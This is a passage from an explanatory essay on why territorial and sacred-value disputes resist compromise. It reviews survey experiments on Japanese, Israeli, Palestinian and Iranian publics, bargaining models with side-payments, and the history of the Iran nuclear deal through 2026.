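In *Territorial Gains and Losses* (2018), Braniff traces all-or-nothing demands to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Braniff argues that a shift in power makes the two states' reference points diverge. The rising state feels entitled to more than it has, while the declining state still judges outcomes against what it used to have, so a compromise can seem like a loss to both.

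Suppose that A and B each regard a whole territory as theirs, and that the first part of a loss hurts most. If the pain is the square root of the share lost, losing everything hurts by 1 and losing a quarter already hurts by 0.5. A war at even odds brings a one-half chance of losing everything, which hurts by 0.5 on average, and the fighting adds another 0.1. Each side therefore prefers a settlement to war only if it gives up less than 36 percent of the territory, which would hurt by less than 0.6. Since each insists on keeping more than 64 percent, no division can satisfy both. If pain were proportional to the loss, each would accept anything above 40 percent, and they could easily reach a deal.

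The bargaining range disappears here because both sides would rather gamble than accept a certain loss. Fearon doubted that many leaders love risk in general, but prospect theory suggests that ordinary people may seek risk when they think they are about to lose something that belongs to them.

In Braniff's survey experiment, participants he led to think in terms of losses were less willing to compromise. He also applies the argument to Israel and Palestine, Taiwan and Ireland. The argument fits Ulster about as well as Goddard's does, since unionists who measured every proposal against the existing Union, and who could no longer rely on the House of Lords, would have seen any Dublin parliament as a loss. But it is hard to establish a reference point independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because a scholar who sees a state refuse to compromise can nearly always find some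 earlier, better position against which compromise would count as a loss.

Reference points also vary among people who live through the same shift in power. *Support and Nonsupport for Nationalist Rebellion* draws on interviews in Northern Ireland in 1998 and in the West Bank and Gaza in 1999. People in identical social circumstances defined their reference points differently, and this affected how they saw violence. Politicians may also be able to move reference points. Carter (2023), in *My Country is Occupied*, reports an experiment in Romania in which stories about past territorial loss shifted people's reference point to an imagined past and changed their attitudes to political ambiguity. If stories alone can do this, reference points can move without a change in the balance of power, and Henripin's propagandists could also use the psychology of loss.

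### What the public will accept

Several of these accounts make claims about ordinary citizens, which researchers can test by varying what people read about a dispute. The largest such experiment took place in Japan, a useful setting because its disputed islands have few or no Japanese residents and no holy sites. Japan denies that any dispute exists over the Senkaku islands, and South Korea does the same for the islands it calls Dokdo. All-or-nothing claims have still persisted for decades in both places, which is hard to explain with a theory like Goddard's that traces such claims to negotiation.

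Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Belief in Territorial Indivisibility and Public Preferences for Dispute Resolution*, surveyed 2,621 Japanese adults in September 2016. Everyone read about a dispute with a neighbouring country over an island. The researchers randomly varied whether the neighbour was militarily strong or weak, whether the island was known to have economic value, and whether it had historically belonged to Japan, to the neighbour or to nobody. Respondents then said which of four outcomes they could accept, ranging from joint sovereignty to exclusive Japanese control, with or without compensation for the neighbour.

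A single phrase saying that the island had once belonged to Japan greatly reduced support for sharing it. Only 25 percent accepted joint sovereignty and use in that version, compared with 42 or 45 percent in the other two, and exclusive control without compensation became by far the most popular outcome. The neighbour's strength and the island's economic value had no such effect.

The researchers also told half of the respondents that international organizations would monitor the compensation agreement, but this did not make it more acceptable. If people had rejected the deal mainly because they expected the neighbour to break it, as a commitment problem would imply, monitoring should have helped at least a little. Monitoring is weaker than enforcement, but the result suggests that respondents disliked the terms themselves.

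The strictest believers, who accepted only exclusive control without compensation, made up 16 percent of respondents (381 of 2,389), leaving out people who were unsure about every outcome. Some of them may not have been especially rigid, since a person who thinks that Japan already owns an island may see no reason to pay for it. None of the four outcomes offered Japan money to give the island up.

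| Policy | Accept only full control | Accept some compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | 59% | 26% |
| Limited military action | 77% | 38% |
| Full military action | 57% | 18% |

The table gives the estimated share of each group that found a policy appropriate, and respondents could approve of more than one. The strict group was much more willing to use force, but 87 percent of it also approved of taking the dispute to an international body such as the International Court of Justice. In a similar survey in China, Fang and Li found that only 38 percent of the strict group supported arbitration. This is probably because China already controls some of the islands it claims, while Japan lacks control in two of its three disputes and has less to lose in court.

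The researchers could randomly assign the island's history but not the belief that the island was indivisible, so a generally hawkish outlook may explain part of the gap in the table. The strict group was no more willing than others to use force among the 423 respondents who had only the dispute with China in mind, but it was more willing among the 135 who were thinking of South Korea. The South Korea sample is small, but the contrast suggests that people who refuse to compromise still consider how strong the opponent is.

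Historical and symbolic arguments do not always have the strongest effect. In *Framing consensus* (2015), Zellman gave people in Israel different reasons for keeping East Jerusalem, the Golan Heights and the West Bank, based on homeland, security, prosperity or settlement. Only particular reasons rallied broad support for keeping each territory, and some made people more conciliatory. A later experiment in Serbia, reported in Zellman's *Uneven ground* (2018), tested arguments about Kosovo, Bosnia and Montenegro. Appeals to national identity were not necessarily better than appeals to security or economic benefit at persuading Serbs that the land belonged to the homeland or that Serbia should pursue it.

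The results from Japan and Serbia may differ because the Japanese respondents were judging an unnamed island, so one sentence about it could decide their view. Serbs have heard about Kosovo all their lives and probably learn nothing new from another sentence about its place in their history. It may therefore be easier for a government to create a belief in indivisibility about an obscure territory than about a famous one.

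### Who could undo the belief?

Henripin argues that the government that fostered a belief has the best chance of weakening it, at least where it still controls the schools and newspapers. Goddard thinks leaders have less freedom, because any new justification has to keep the supporters the old one attracted and also make sense to the other side. Hassner looks to religious authorities in disputes over holy sites. When militants seized the Grand Mosque of Mecca in 1979, Saudi clerics ruled that troops could fight inside it, although violence is normally forbidden there. No general could have given that permission on his own. If Braniff is right, persuasion may matter less than time, because people have to get used to what they now hold, which they can do only if the balance of power stops shifting.

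Toft warned against assuming that a belief is easy to change because people created it. She argued that a socially constructed indivisibility may be no different from a natural one for bargaining purposes. Zhou's experiments in India support her, as leaders' attempts to moderate attitudes towards Kashmir generally failed. Indian leaders might survive a compromise because the issue has little effect on votes, but they would probably have to make it before most of the public agreed.

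Events may change minds more than speeches do. In two further experiments in India, *The Causes and Consequences of Territorial Disputes* (Charaniya 2026) found that people who learned that India had settled a border dispute by negotiation became modestly more willing to settle with its other neighbours. Exposure to violence had a stronger effect, sharply reducing support for a peaceful settlement with all of them, including those not involved in the fighting.

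## What happens when people are offered money for something sacred?

When people will not change their minds about a stake, a negotiator can still try to pay them to give it up. A higher offer makes people more likely to sell ordinary goods, but a research team working with Israelis and Palestinians found that when sacred values were involved, an added benefit made many people angrier and more supportive of violence. This backfire effect matters to the theory of war because side-payments are the standard remedy for an indivisible stake.

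### Why an offer can cause outrage

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, trace the outrage to the act of comparison. Shoppers may find it hard to compare apples and oranges, but they feel no shame in doing so. A father who works out what he would charge for his child has failed as a father, even if he decides not to sell. The theory predicts that onlookers will respond with moral outrage, which combines anger, harsh judgment of the offender's character and a wish to punish. It also predicts that people who have considered such an exchange themselves will feel tainted and try to reaffirm their loyalties, a response the psychologists call moral cleansing. In two experiments, proposals to put a price on sacred values produced both reactions.

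Outrage should also grow the longer someone considers the offer, even if they refuse it. A government that receives an offer for holy land therefore has a reason to reject it at once, before its officials have worked out whether the terms are good.

People find it easier to give up one sacred value for another than for money. Psychologists call an exchange between two sacred values a tragic trade-off. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, compared taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs in two experiments. They argue that a sacred value can make a decision easier, because someone who rules out an exchange has nothing left to weigh. Participants' negative emotions and sense of difficulty followed different patterns, so an offer may upset people and still be easy to refuse.

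The kind of benefit can matter more than its size. In a survey of more than 1,200 Palestinians, researchers asked about delaying a suicide bombing, either for the sake of a sick father or to save the lives of a whole family. People who saw political compromise as a violation of sacred values were more willing to delay for the father alone, while the others were more willing to delay for the whole family. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, explain that caring for a sick father is itself a duty, whereas a bomber who holds back to spare the family from retaliation looks like a coward.

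Researchers usually identify a sacred value by asking whether any benefit, however large, would persuade someone to give it up. In *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012) gave participants pairs of opposing statements, on subjects ranging from belief in God to a preference for Macs over PCs. Participants chose one statement from each pair and then said whether they would switch to the other for some amount of money. The researchers counted every refusal as a sacred value. In an earlier study with the same list, refusals strongly predicted whether people would auction off a value for real money.

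Refusing to sell is a loose test of whether a value is sacred, though. The 334 Americans in the first study refused to sell an average of 22 of the 31 statements, and few people can hold that many things sacred in the way a pilgrim holds a shrine sacred. The answers also depend on context. In a second study, with 56 participants, those who had just answered questions about their religious practice claimed about 16 sacred values, while the others claimed 13.5.

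### Six peace deals

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested the idea on people with a stake in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. Many settlers would have to leave their homes if a Palestinian state were created. The refugees claim a right to return to homes inside Israel, and most Palestinian student suicide bombers had belonged to Hamas.

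All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they said that no benefit to their people could ever justify the concession. Forty-six percent of the settlers were absolutists about giving up any part of the Land of Israel, 54 percent of the students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return, and more than 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

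The researchers ran two experiments with each group. Every deal would have created a Jewish state and a Palestinian state side by side. A randomly chosen third of the participants judged the deal on its own, and another third judged the same deal with an added benefit.

| Participants | Main concession in the bare deal | Added benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
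| Settlers | Israel recognises the refugees' right of return as legitimate, but admits none of them | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in the Palestinian state | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of the fear of Israeli violence |
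| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years |

An extra benefit should never make a deal less attractive to someone who is weighing costs against gains. As expected, the benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who were not absolutists, but it increased both among absolutists. This difference appeared in all four experiments with settlers and students. Absolutist refugees reacted like the other absolutists.

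The final third of the participants judged a version of the deal in which the other side gave up something it held sacred. Absolutists opposed this version less than the deal with nothing added, and among the Palestinian students, such a concession from Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Participants thought these deals were no more likely to bring peace, so greater trust does not seem to explain the change.

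Atran and Axelrod say that people take a material offer as an insult. Absolutist settlers still reacted more strongly when the money came from the United States rather than an enemy. This fits better with Tetlock's view that the exchange itself is offensive than with the idea that the insult lies in taking money from an enemy.

The reaction to the promise of peace and prosperity is more surprising, because the promise involved no money and peace is what any settlement offers. If absolutists object even to hearing that a concession would make them safer, a leader who argues for a compromise by listing its benefits may lose some of the people the argument is meant to persuade.

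### What leaders answered

At least one political leader has objected to being offered money for something sacred, though leaders might be expected to be more pragmatic than settlers and students. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) reports interviews from February 2007 with 14 people in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories who agreed to be quoted. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. When the researchers added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he became more emphatic and said, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He thought an Israeli apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because something would still have to be done about the houses and land that Palestinians had lost.

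The researchers asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, whether he would seriously consider a two-state solution along the 1967 borders if all the major Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, but added that the Palestinians would have to prove their sincerity and change their textbooks. He also wanted the border adjusted to put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

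The researchers conclude that leaders react as their publics do, except that leaders treat a symbolic concession as a condition for serious talks rather than as enough in itself. But the published answers contain only one clear case of the backfire effect, Abu Marzouk's, because the question to Netanyahu did not include a payment. Abu Marzouk, a Hamas leader speaking on the record, could hardly have named a price, since he would have enraged his supporters and told Israel how little it needed to offer.

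Abu Marzouk's answer also suggests that absolutists may object to money as a price but not as payment of a debt. He would not sell the right of return, but he did expect something for the lost houses. Similarly, the new state of Israel was desperately short of money, yet it would not consider compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany had publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's rather half-hearted statement in September 1951 was enough for the two countries to begin a reconciliation that included reparations.

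### How far to trust the backfire effect

Random assignment is the main strength of the 2007 experiments. Absolutists who read about an added benefit differed only by chance from absolutists who did not, so the benefit must have caused the extra anger. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to be absolutists. Absolutists may also have been more religious or more distrustful than the other participants, and one of those traits might explain why they reacted differently.

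The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach statistical significance. The contrast between absolutists and others would still be significant in two-tailed tests, since doubling its largest p-value, 0.0065, gives 0.013, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that symbolic gestures reduced absolutist settlers' support for violence is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.06 even in a one-tailed test.

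A bigger weakness is that the deals were imaginary. Nobody received money or had to leave home, and an angry answer had no consequences. At least some of the questions about violence also asked participants how much support they expected among their own group, not what they would do themselves. Outside these studies, people have refused real offers and resisted real pressure. The Lakota Sioux, who are poor, have turned down hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the US government has claimed since 1877. After Hamas came to power in 2006, it endured an international boycott and left its own employees unpaid instead of recognising Israel. These cases show people forgoing large benefits for a principle, but not that the offer or the pressure increased their opposition. Both the Lakota and Hamas may also have wanted to keep a claim alive for later negotiations.

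The sums were smaller than they sound. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $1 billion a year for 100 years is worth about $20 billion up front, or under $3,000 for each of the roughly 7 million people who lived in Israel at the time. The six experiments compared one benefit with none, so they cannot show whether a larger sum backfires more than a smaller one. In a newspaper article, *How Words Could End a War*, Atran and Ginges (2009) nevertheless wrote that larger sums generally caused more disgust. They drew on surveys of nearly 4,000 people, but they reported that everyone judged all three versions of a deal, whereas each participant in the 2007 experiments was assigned to one.

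The clearest test of whether the amount matters involved a different kind of payment, compensation for the family of a suicide bomber. *Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2005 survey in which Palestinians judged a family's request for 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. Respondents found larger requests less acceptable, but this may be only because asking for more seemed greedy. People who disapproved of suicide attacks showed the same pattern, although they did not see the attacks as sacred acts that money could taint.

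Most of the support for the backfire effect comes from one circle of researchers. When Sheikh and colleagues summarised the evidence in 2012, all seven works they cited were by Ginges, Atran, Douglas Medin or their regular co-authors. According to Scientific American, similar experiments in Indonesia and on Iran's nuclear programme gave the same result, but researchers from the same circle ran those too. No unconnected team seems to have repeated the 2007 experiments, and there seems to be no published failure to repeat them. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent review based on the group's own work, says only that attempts to buy off committed extremists "could well backfire".

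### What other teams have found

*Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, by other researchers, reports that young Israeli Jews' support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with any practical improvement they expected from it. This supports the idea that people do not judge such conflicts only by gains and losses, but it does not test how they respond to offers of money.

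Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018), in *Contested Ground*, used survey experiments to separate Israelis' material reasons for wanting to keep the West Bank from their symbolic ones. They found that a substantial part of the Jewish population, including many voters for centrist and moderate right-wing parties, was attached to the territory for symbolic reasons. They conclude that this considerably narrows the range of deals open to an Israeli leader, whichever parties are in the coalition. Their result answers the objection that the settlers in the 2007 experiments are a small and unusual minority. It does not show that centrist voters would refuse every offer, since a person can love a place for its history and still give it up for enough in return.

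*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. In the spring of 2022, 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis ranked possible peace deals. Each deal covered eight issues, including settlements, the status of Jerusalem, access to holy sites and water. Each issue could either stay as it was or change in one specified way, giving 256 possible deals. The researchers estimated how much each population valued each change, then added up the values for each deal. By these estimates, both populations on average preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo.

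This result can be reconciled with publics full of absolutists because the studies measured different things. Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that people can trade one issue off against another, which an absolutist refuses to do. A public can also favour a deal on average while a large minority violently opposes it. The eight issues did not include the refugees' right of return, the claim that absolutists were most likely to hold sacred in the 2007 surveys. The ranking also predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and Israelis who had been exposed to violence were already less willing to compromise.

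How much an absolutist minority can restrain a government depends on politics. Ginges and colleagues note that small shifts in opinion can decide elections. In the 2006 Palestinian election, Hamas won 57 percent of the seats with 44 percent of the vote, against 41 percent for its rival Fatah. Leaders may also find absolutists hard to win over. *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* reports studies in which Palestinians who held the disputed issues sacred were less open to social influence than others and tended not to see ways out of the conflict.

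### Are these values only "pseudosacred"?

Tetlock doubts that most sacred values are as absolute as people claim. He and his colleagues wrote in 2000 that communities may declare something infinitely valuable, but their members' choices can contradict this. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that psychologists have mostly observed deference to sacred values when little was at stake, and that this deference must weaken as the stakes rise, because nobody can spend without limit on every sacred cause. A government that calls human life priceless still has to decide how much to spend on safer roads. It therefore sets an implicit price and hopes that its opponents will not draw attention to it.

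Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, tested a version of this claim on 212 business students. In each pair, one student represented a timber company with the right to cut four groves of trees, and the other a Native American tribe to whom the land was sacred. They negotiated over how many groves to cut, how to cut them, and how many schools the company would pay for. If they failed to agree, the dispute would go to court. Before the talks, some students wrote a passionate essay about their principles, while others planned their approach.

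Writing about principles made agreement less likely only when both students had a good chance in court. Among those pairs, 21 percent of the ones who had written about principles failed to agree, against 4 percent of the others. When both students had a poor chance, every pair who had written about principles reached a deal, while 8 percent of the others did not. The researchers conclude that people hold to their principles when they have a good alternative to a deal, and that such issues are often better called "pseudo-sacred".

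The difference between 21 and 4 percent is about five failed negotiations compared with one. The students were also playing roles, and on the score sheet in their instructions, two schools made up for the loss of one sacred grove. The experiment therefore shows what happens when negotiators dwell on principles, which may differ from what happens when they hold something sacred.

Even so, the result has a direct parallel in the bargaining model, where the alternative to an agreement between two states is war rather than a court case. If sacred values are partly a luxury, they should make agreement hardest when both sides think they could do well in a war, and a state that expects to lose badly should be more willing to compromise. Suicide bombers and some hopeless rebellions suggest that some people refuse to compromise even then.

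The Atran and Ginges group replies to Tetlock that people gave up their sacred values easily in earlier experiments because most of the participants were American students considering unrealistic scenarios, whereas settlers and refugees were judging the fate of their own homes. In a second reply, Atran and Axelrod object to the suggestion that people who refuse money are really holding out for a greater reward, such as eternal glory. They argue that this could explain any refusal after the event and so predicts nothing.

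The second reply is fair, but it also applies to their own position. If an absolutist eventually accepts a deal, a defender of sacred values can say that the value was never really sacred. To settle the matter, researchers would have to identify absolutists in advance and follow what they do as the real gains or losses grow. The real-money auctions did this on a small scale, but experimenters can't do the same with a homeland.

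The two camps also disagree less than the word "pseudosacred" implies. Ginges and colleagues accept that sacred values do not have infinite worth, since people rank them and give one up for another. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* describes a possible example from Israel, where information about potential losses from the conflict changed attitudes more than information about the gains from peace. Among non-religious Israelis, a future threat to the country's democracy could shift opinion. Democracy is a value in its own right, so appealing to it did not require people to put a price on land. Scientific American adds that careful wording can make a trade-off seem less taboo.

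A value can therefore be pseudosacred and still block a deal. Perhaps most absolutists would give way for some enormous benefit, or after enough years of war. But if every offer a real government could afford only makes them angrier, their willingness to accept a larger one doesn't affect the negotiation.

### What happens to the bargaining range

The earlier example of the indivisible city shows how the backfire effect would affect a side-payment. The whole city was worth 1 to each state, and A could keep it peacefully by paying B between 0.32 and 0.52. Now suppose B's people hold the city sacred, and each unit of payment lowers B's satisfaction by half a unit. These numbers are hypothetical.

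| | Worth to A | Worth to B if it welcomes money | Worth to B if money offends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the city and pays nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A pays 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| A pays 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.21 |
| A pays 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If payment offends B, no payment can prevent war. Giving up the city for nothing would leave B's satisfaction at 0, which B already considers worse than war, and any offence, however mild, would lower it further. Payment would fail even if B's people were merely indifferent to money, because B's satisfaction would stay at 0, below the 0.32 needed to keep the peace.

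An offer can also backfire by making B more willing to fight than before. If the insult makes fighting back worth an extra 0.1 to B, the value of war to B rises from 0.32 to 0.42. Any other settlement then has to give B at least 0.42, so the offer has increased what A must concede for peace.

No real state consists only of absolutists. If 46 percent of B's people were absolutists, as among the settlers, a government that needed majority support to accept a payment would have to win over about 93 percent of everyone else. If 80 percent were absolutists, as among the refugees, it could not get a majority. A government that could ignore its public might still accept the payment if its own members did not hold the city sacred.

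A lottery avoids the offer of money. The original draw was worth 0.40 to B, against 0.32 for war. Whether B would still agree to the draw depends on what its people find intolerable. If they dread losing the city equally by draw or by war, the dread doesn't affect B's choice, because each brings a 60 percent chance of loss. B still prefers the draw because fighting would damage the city.

If they object instead to agreeing that the city might be lost, their objection applies to the draw but not to war. A leader who accepts a draw has consented to giving up the holy city if the draw goes against him, while a soldier who loses it in battle has not. B would refuse the original draw if this objection were worth more than 0.08, the difference between 0.40 and 0.32. A could offer B odds of up to 52 percent before A would rather fight. This would overcome an objection worth less than 0.20, but not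 the objection of someone who thinks such consent is never permissible.

Some evidence suggests that people find the violation of a sacred value easier to accept when it is a risk rather than a certainty. Tenbrunsel and colleagues cite a study by Baron and Leshner (2000), who found that people were readier to allow a genetically engineered wheat when the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 10. B's chance of losing the city is 6 in 10, so this finding gives little reason to expect B to accept a lottery. A lottery might still seem fairer than a payment, because A would also risk its claim, and absolutists were less hostile to deals in which the other side made a sacrifice. No experiment seems to have offered absolutists a lottery over something they held sacred.

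Even if B agreed to the draw, the commitment problem would remain. Payment in instalments could no longer solve it, because the threat to stop the payments gives B no reason to keep the peace when its people regard them as an insult.

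## Is Iran's nuclear program a sacred value, and has that blocked a deal?

Iran's nuclear program is a test of whether people can hold something sacred when it is neither religious nor old. The program began under the Shah, and the Islamic Republic revived it in the mid-1980s, during the war with Iraq. The main dispute is over enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power stations need uranium enriched to a few percent and a weapon needs about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Iranian officials say the program is peaceful and call it an "inalienable right". Western governments have mostly responded with sanctions and offers to lift them. If enough Iranians hold the program sacred, the sanctions and offers could have made a deal harder to reach.

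### Two experiments with Iranians

Psychologists connected with the 2007 experiments with Israelis and Palestinians first looked for such an effect in a small online survey. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) reports the responses of 75 Iranians, nearly all university graduates, who were questioned in English. Eight said Iran should not stop the program however great the benefits. Participants then judged an imaginary deal in which Iran gave up the program and the United States drastically cut its military aid to Israel. For half of them, the European Union also paid Iran $40 billion. Among the eight, those who read about the money predicted more public anger than the others. The difference was statistically significant, but eight people are too few to support a conclusion about Iran.

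*Iranian Nukes* (2010), a commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, objected that the survey's other answers were good news for negotiators. About half of the participants would have stopped the program if the benefits were great enough, and more than a fifth wanted to stop it anyway. The survey questions also referred to "the nuclear program" without separating energy from weapons. Leaders of Iran's opposition Green Movement, for example, seemed to favour a peaceful program but opposed a bomb.

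In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians in Farsi, recruiting them through websites and email lists. They asked 1,418 of them about a nuclear energy program and the other 579 about a nuclear weapons program. They counted the program as sacred to anyone who said that no benefit could justify stopping it.

Each participant then read one of three deals, chosen at random. In the basic version, Iran and Israel both gave up their nuclear programs and surrendered their facilities to the United Nations. The second version added $40 billion for Iran. The third added a warning that the United Nations would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they would approve of the deal and how angry they thought Iranians would be if their government accepted it.

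| | Nuclear energy | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,418 | 579 |
| Held the program sacred | 193 (14%) | 75 (13%) |
| Effect of money or a threat on this group's approval | Lower (p = 0.04, one-tailed) | No significant effect |
| Effect on the anger this group predicted | Higher (p = 0.01) | No significant effect |

The reaction to the energy deals remained when the researchers controlled for how misleading participants found the deal, so suspicion did not seem to explain it. People who did not hold nuclear energy sacred reacted similarly to all three versions.

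The evidence is stronger for anger than for approval. The drop in participants' own approval would not be significant in a two-tailed test (p = 0.08). The anger result is significant in that test, but it concerns what participants expected other Iranians to feel.

The researchers also pooled responses to the offer and the threat after finding no significant difference between them. Only about 65 people who held nuclear energy sacred would have read each version, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The pooled result can't show whether the money, the threat or both caused the reaction, but the researchers present the study as the first evidence that threats backfire as well as offers.

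The $40 billion also won no extra support from the other 86 percent, which is odd because an added benefit made people who were not absolutists less angry in the 2007 experiments. The Iranian participants may have doubted that the money would arrive or thought it too little, at roughly $540 per person in Iran at the time. Either way, the experiment offers little evidence that a payment of this size would have worked even if nobody had held the program sacred.

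The survey's sample did not represent Iran as a whole, and the true share of Iranians who treated the nuclear program as a sacred value in 2010 was probably higher than 14 percent. The participants were 83 percent male and about 30 years old on average. Of those asked about energy, three quarters had a degree and only 56 percent lived in Iran. Across both experiments, sacred values were more common among people inside the country (15 percent) than among those abroad (10 percent), and more common in rural provinces than around the big cities. They were also about three times as common among people who preferred the flag of the Islamic Republic as among those who preferred another flag, so the share was probably highest among the government's supporters. Iran has since made a nuclear deal, seen it collapse and fought two wars, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion now.

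### Did energy and weapons really differ?

The data do not establish the researchers' conclusion that the backfire effect was specific to nuclear energy. An effect that is equally large in two groups can be statistically significant in one and not in the other, especially when the second group is much smaller.

Only 75 people held nuclear weapons sacred, and about 25 of them would have read the plain deal. This small sample would have made the comparison about 1.6 times less precise than the one for the energy group. If money and threats affected both groups equally, the expected p-values in two-tailed tests would have been around 0.12 for anger and 0.28 for approval, so the researchers would probably have reported no effect for weapons even though one existed.

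The right test of whether the extra reaction among people with sacred values differed between energy and weapons is a three-way interaction. The researchers found p-values of 0.07 for anger and 0.55 for approval. The anger result hints at a difference, but neither is significant. The survey does show that participants thought better of nuclear energy than of nuclear weapons. They were more likely to say that energy would earn Iran respect, that it had national value and that having it was a religious duty.

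### What the 2015 deal left in place

Iranian leaders used absolute language years before they made a deal. In 2008 they said Iran would "never ever" compromise. The government compared the dispute to the struggle to nationalise Iranian oil half a century earlier, and a minister likened sanctions to the boycott that non-Muslim Arabs imposed on the Prophet Muhammad and his followers.

Yet in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits in return for sanctions relief in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, an agreement with the United States and five other powers. For 15 years it could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also stored about two thirds of its centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia. The program was easy to divide because negotiators could adjust the enrichment level, the number of machines, the stockpile size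 and how long the limits lasted. The earlier vows look more like the indivisibility claims Henripin describes, which a government makes to get better terms.

*Seizing Nuclear Tehran* (Therme, Egeland and Taha 2022) reviews the disagreement among scholars about what made the deal possible. The political scientist Nicholas Miller credits unexpectedly harsh multilateral sanctions. Trita Parsi, who wrote a history of the negotiations, dates the breakthrough to 2013, when President Obama accepted in principle that Iran could keep enriching uranium on a smaller scale and under inspection. Parsi argues that Obama did so because sanctions had failed and Iran was adding centrifuges faster than the sanctions could hurt the country. Obama held that sanctions had brought Iran into negotiations but could not make it give up enrichment.

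Several observers think a similar deal was available in 2004 or 2005, before the United Nations imposed any nuclear sanctions. Hawks in the George W. Bush administration then wanted Iran to commit to zero enrichment before talks began. If the observers are right, this demand did more to delay a deal than any lack of pressure. But nobody can know what Iran would have signed in 2005, and it had far fewer centrifuges to give up then.

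Sanctions relief and permission to keep enriching uranium probably both mattered. Iran would have had little reason to accept the limits without the relief, and it had refused terms that ended enrichment. The theory of sacred values would predict this if the right to enrich was the sacred part, since the deal left that right alone and exchanged sanctions relief only for limits on how Iran used it. Ordinary bargaining theory would predict the same, because a smaller demand is easier to accept whatever the reason for the resistance. The deal does count against the stronger claim that material offers over the program are bound to backfire. Iran's leaders traded centrifuges and uranium for economic relief, and the minority who might have found this offensive did not stop them.

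Dehghani and colleagues saw support for the backfire effect in Iran's behaviour before the deal, because enrichment had grown as sanctions tightened. But other governments imposed sanctions partly because the program was growing, so the causation could run the other way. A state that expected to bargain would also have reason to build up capacity it could later trade away. *Seizing Nuclear Tehran* overstates the evidence by citing the 2010 experiments as showing that sanctions had increased support for the program. The participants responded to a hypothetical threat, and the researchers did not measure whether existing sanctions had changed their views.

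### Zero enrichment and two wars

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent. When the two countries resumed negotiations in spring 2025, American officials came to insist on zero enrichment, and Iran refused. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined several days later. The strikes set the program back but did not end it. Raz Zimmt writes in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, published in August 2026 by the Israeli research institute INSS, that Iran still had several hundred advanced centrifuges and its prewar stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

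On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. They killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil travels. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and in June signed a memorandum on ending the war.

The memorandum is the closest real-world equivalent of the experiments. According to AFP's *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), the United States promised to work with its regional partners on a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction and economic development. It also promised to end all sanctions on a schedule to be agreed. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides would deal with the enriched uranium on the same schedule as the sanctions, at a minimum by diluting it inside Iran under international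 supervision. They left enrichment itself to the final deal.

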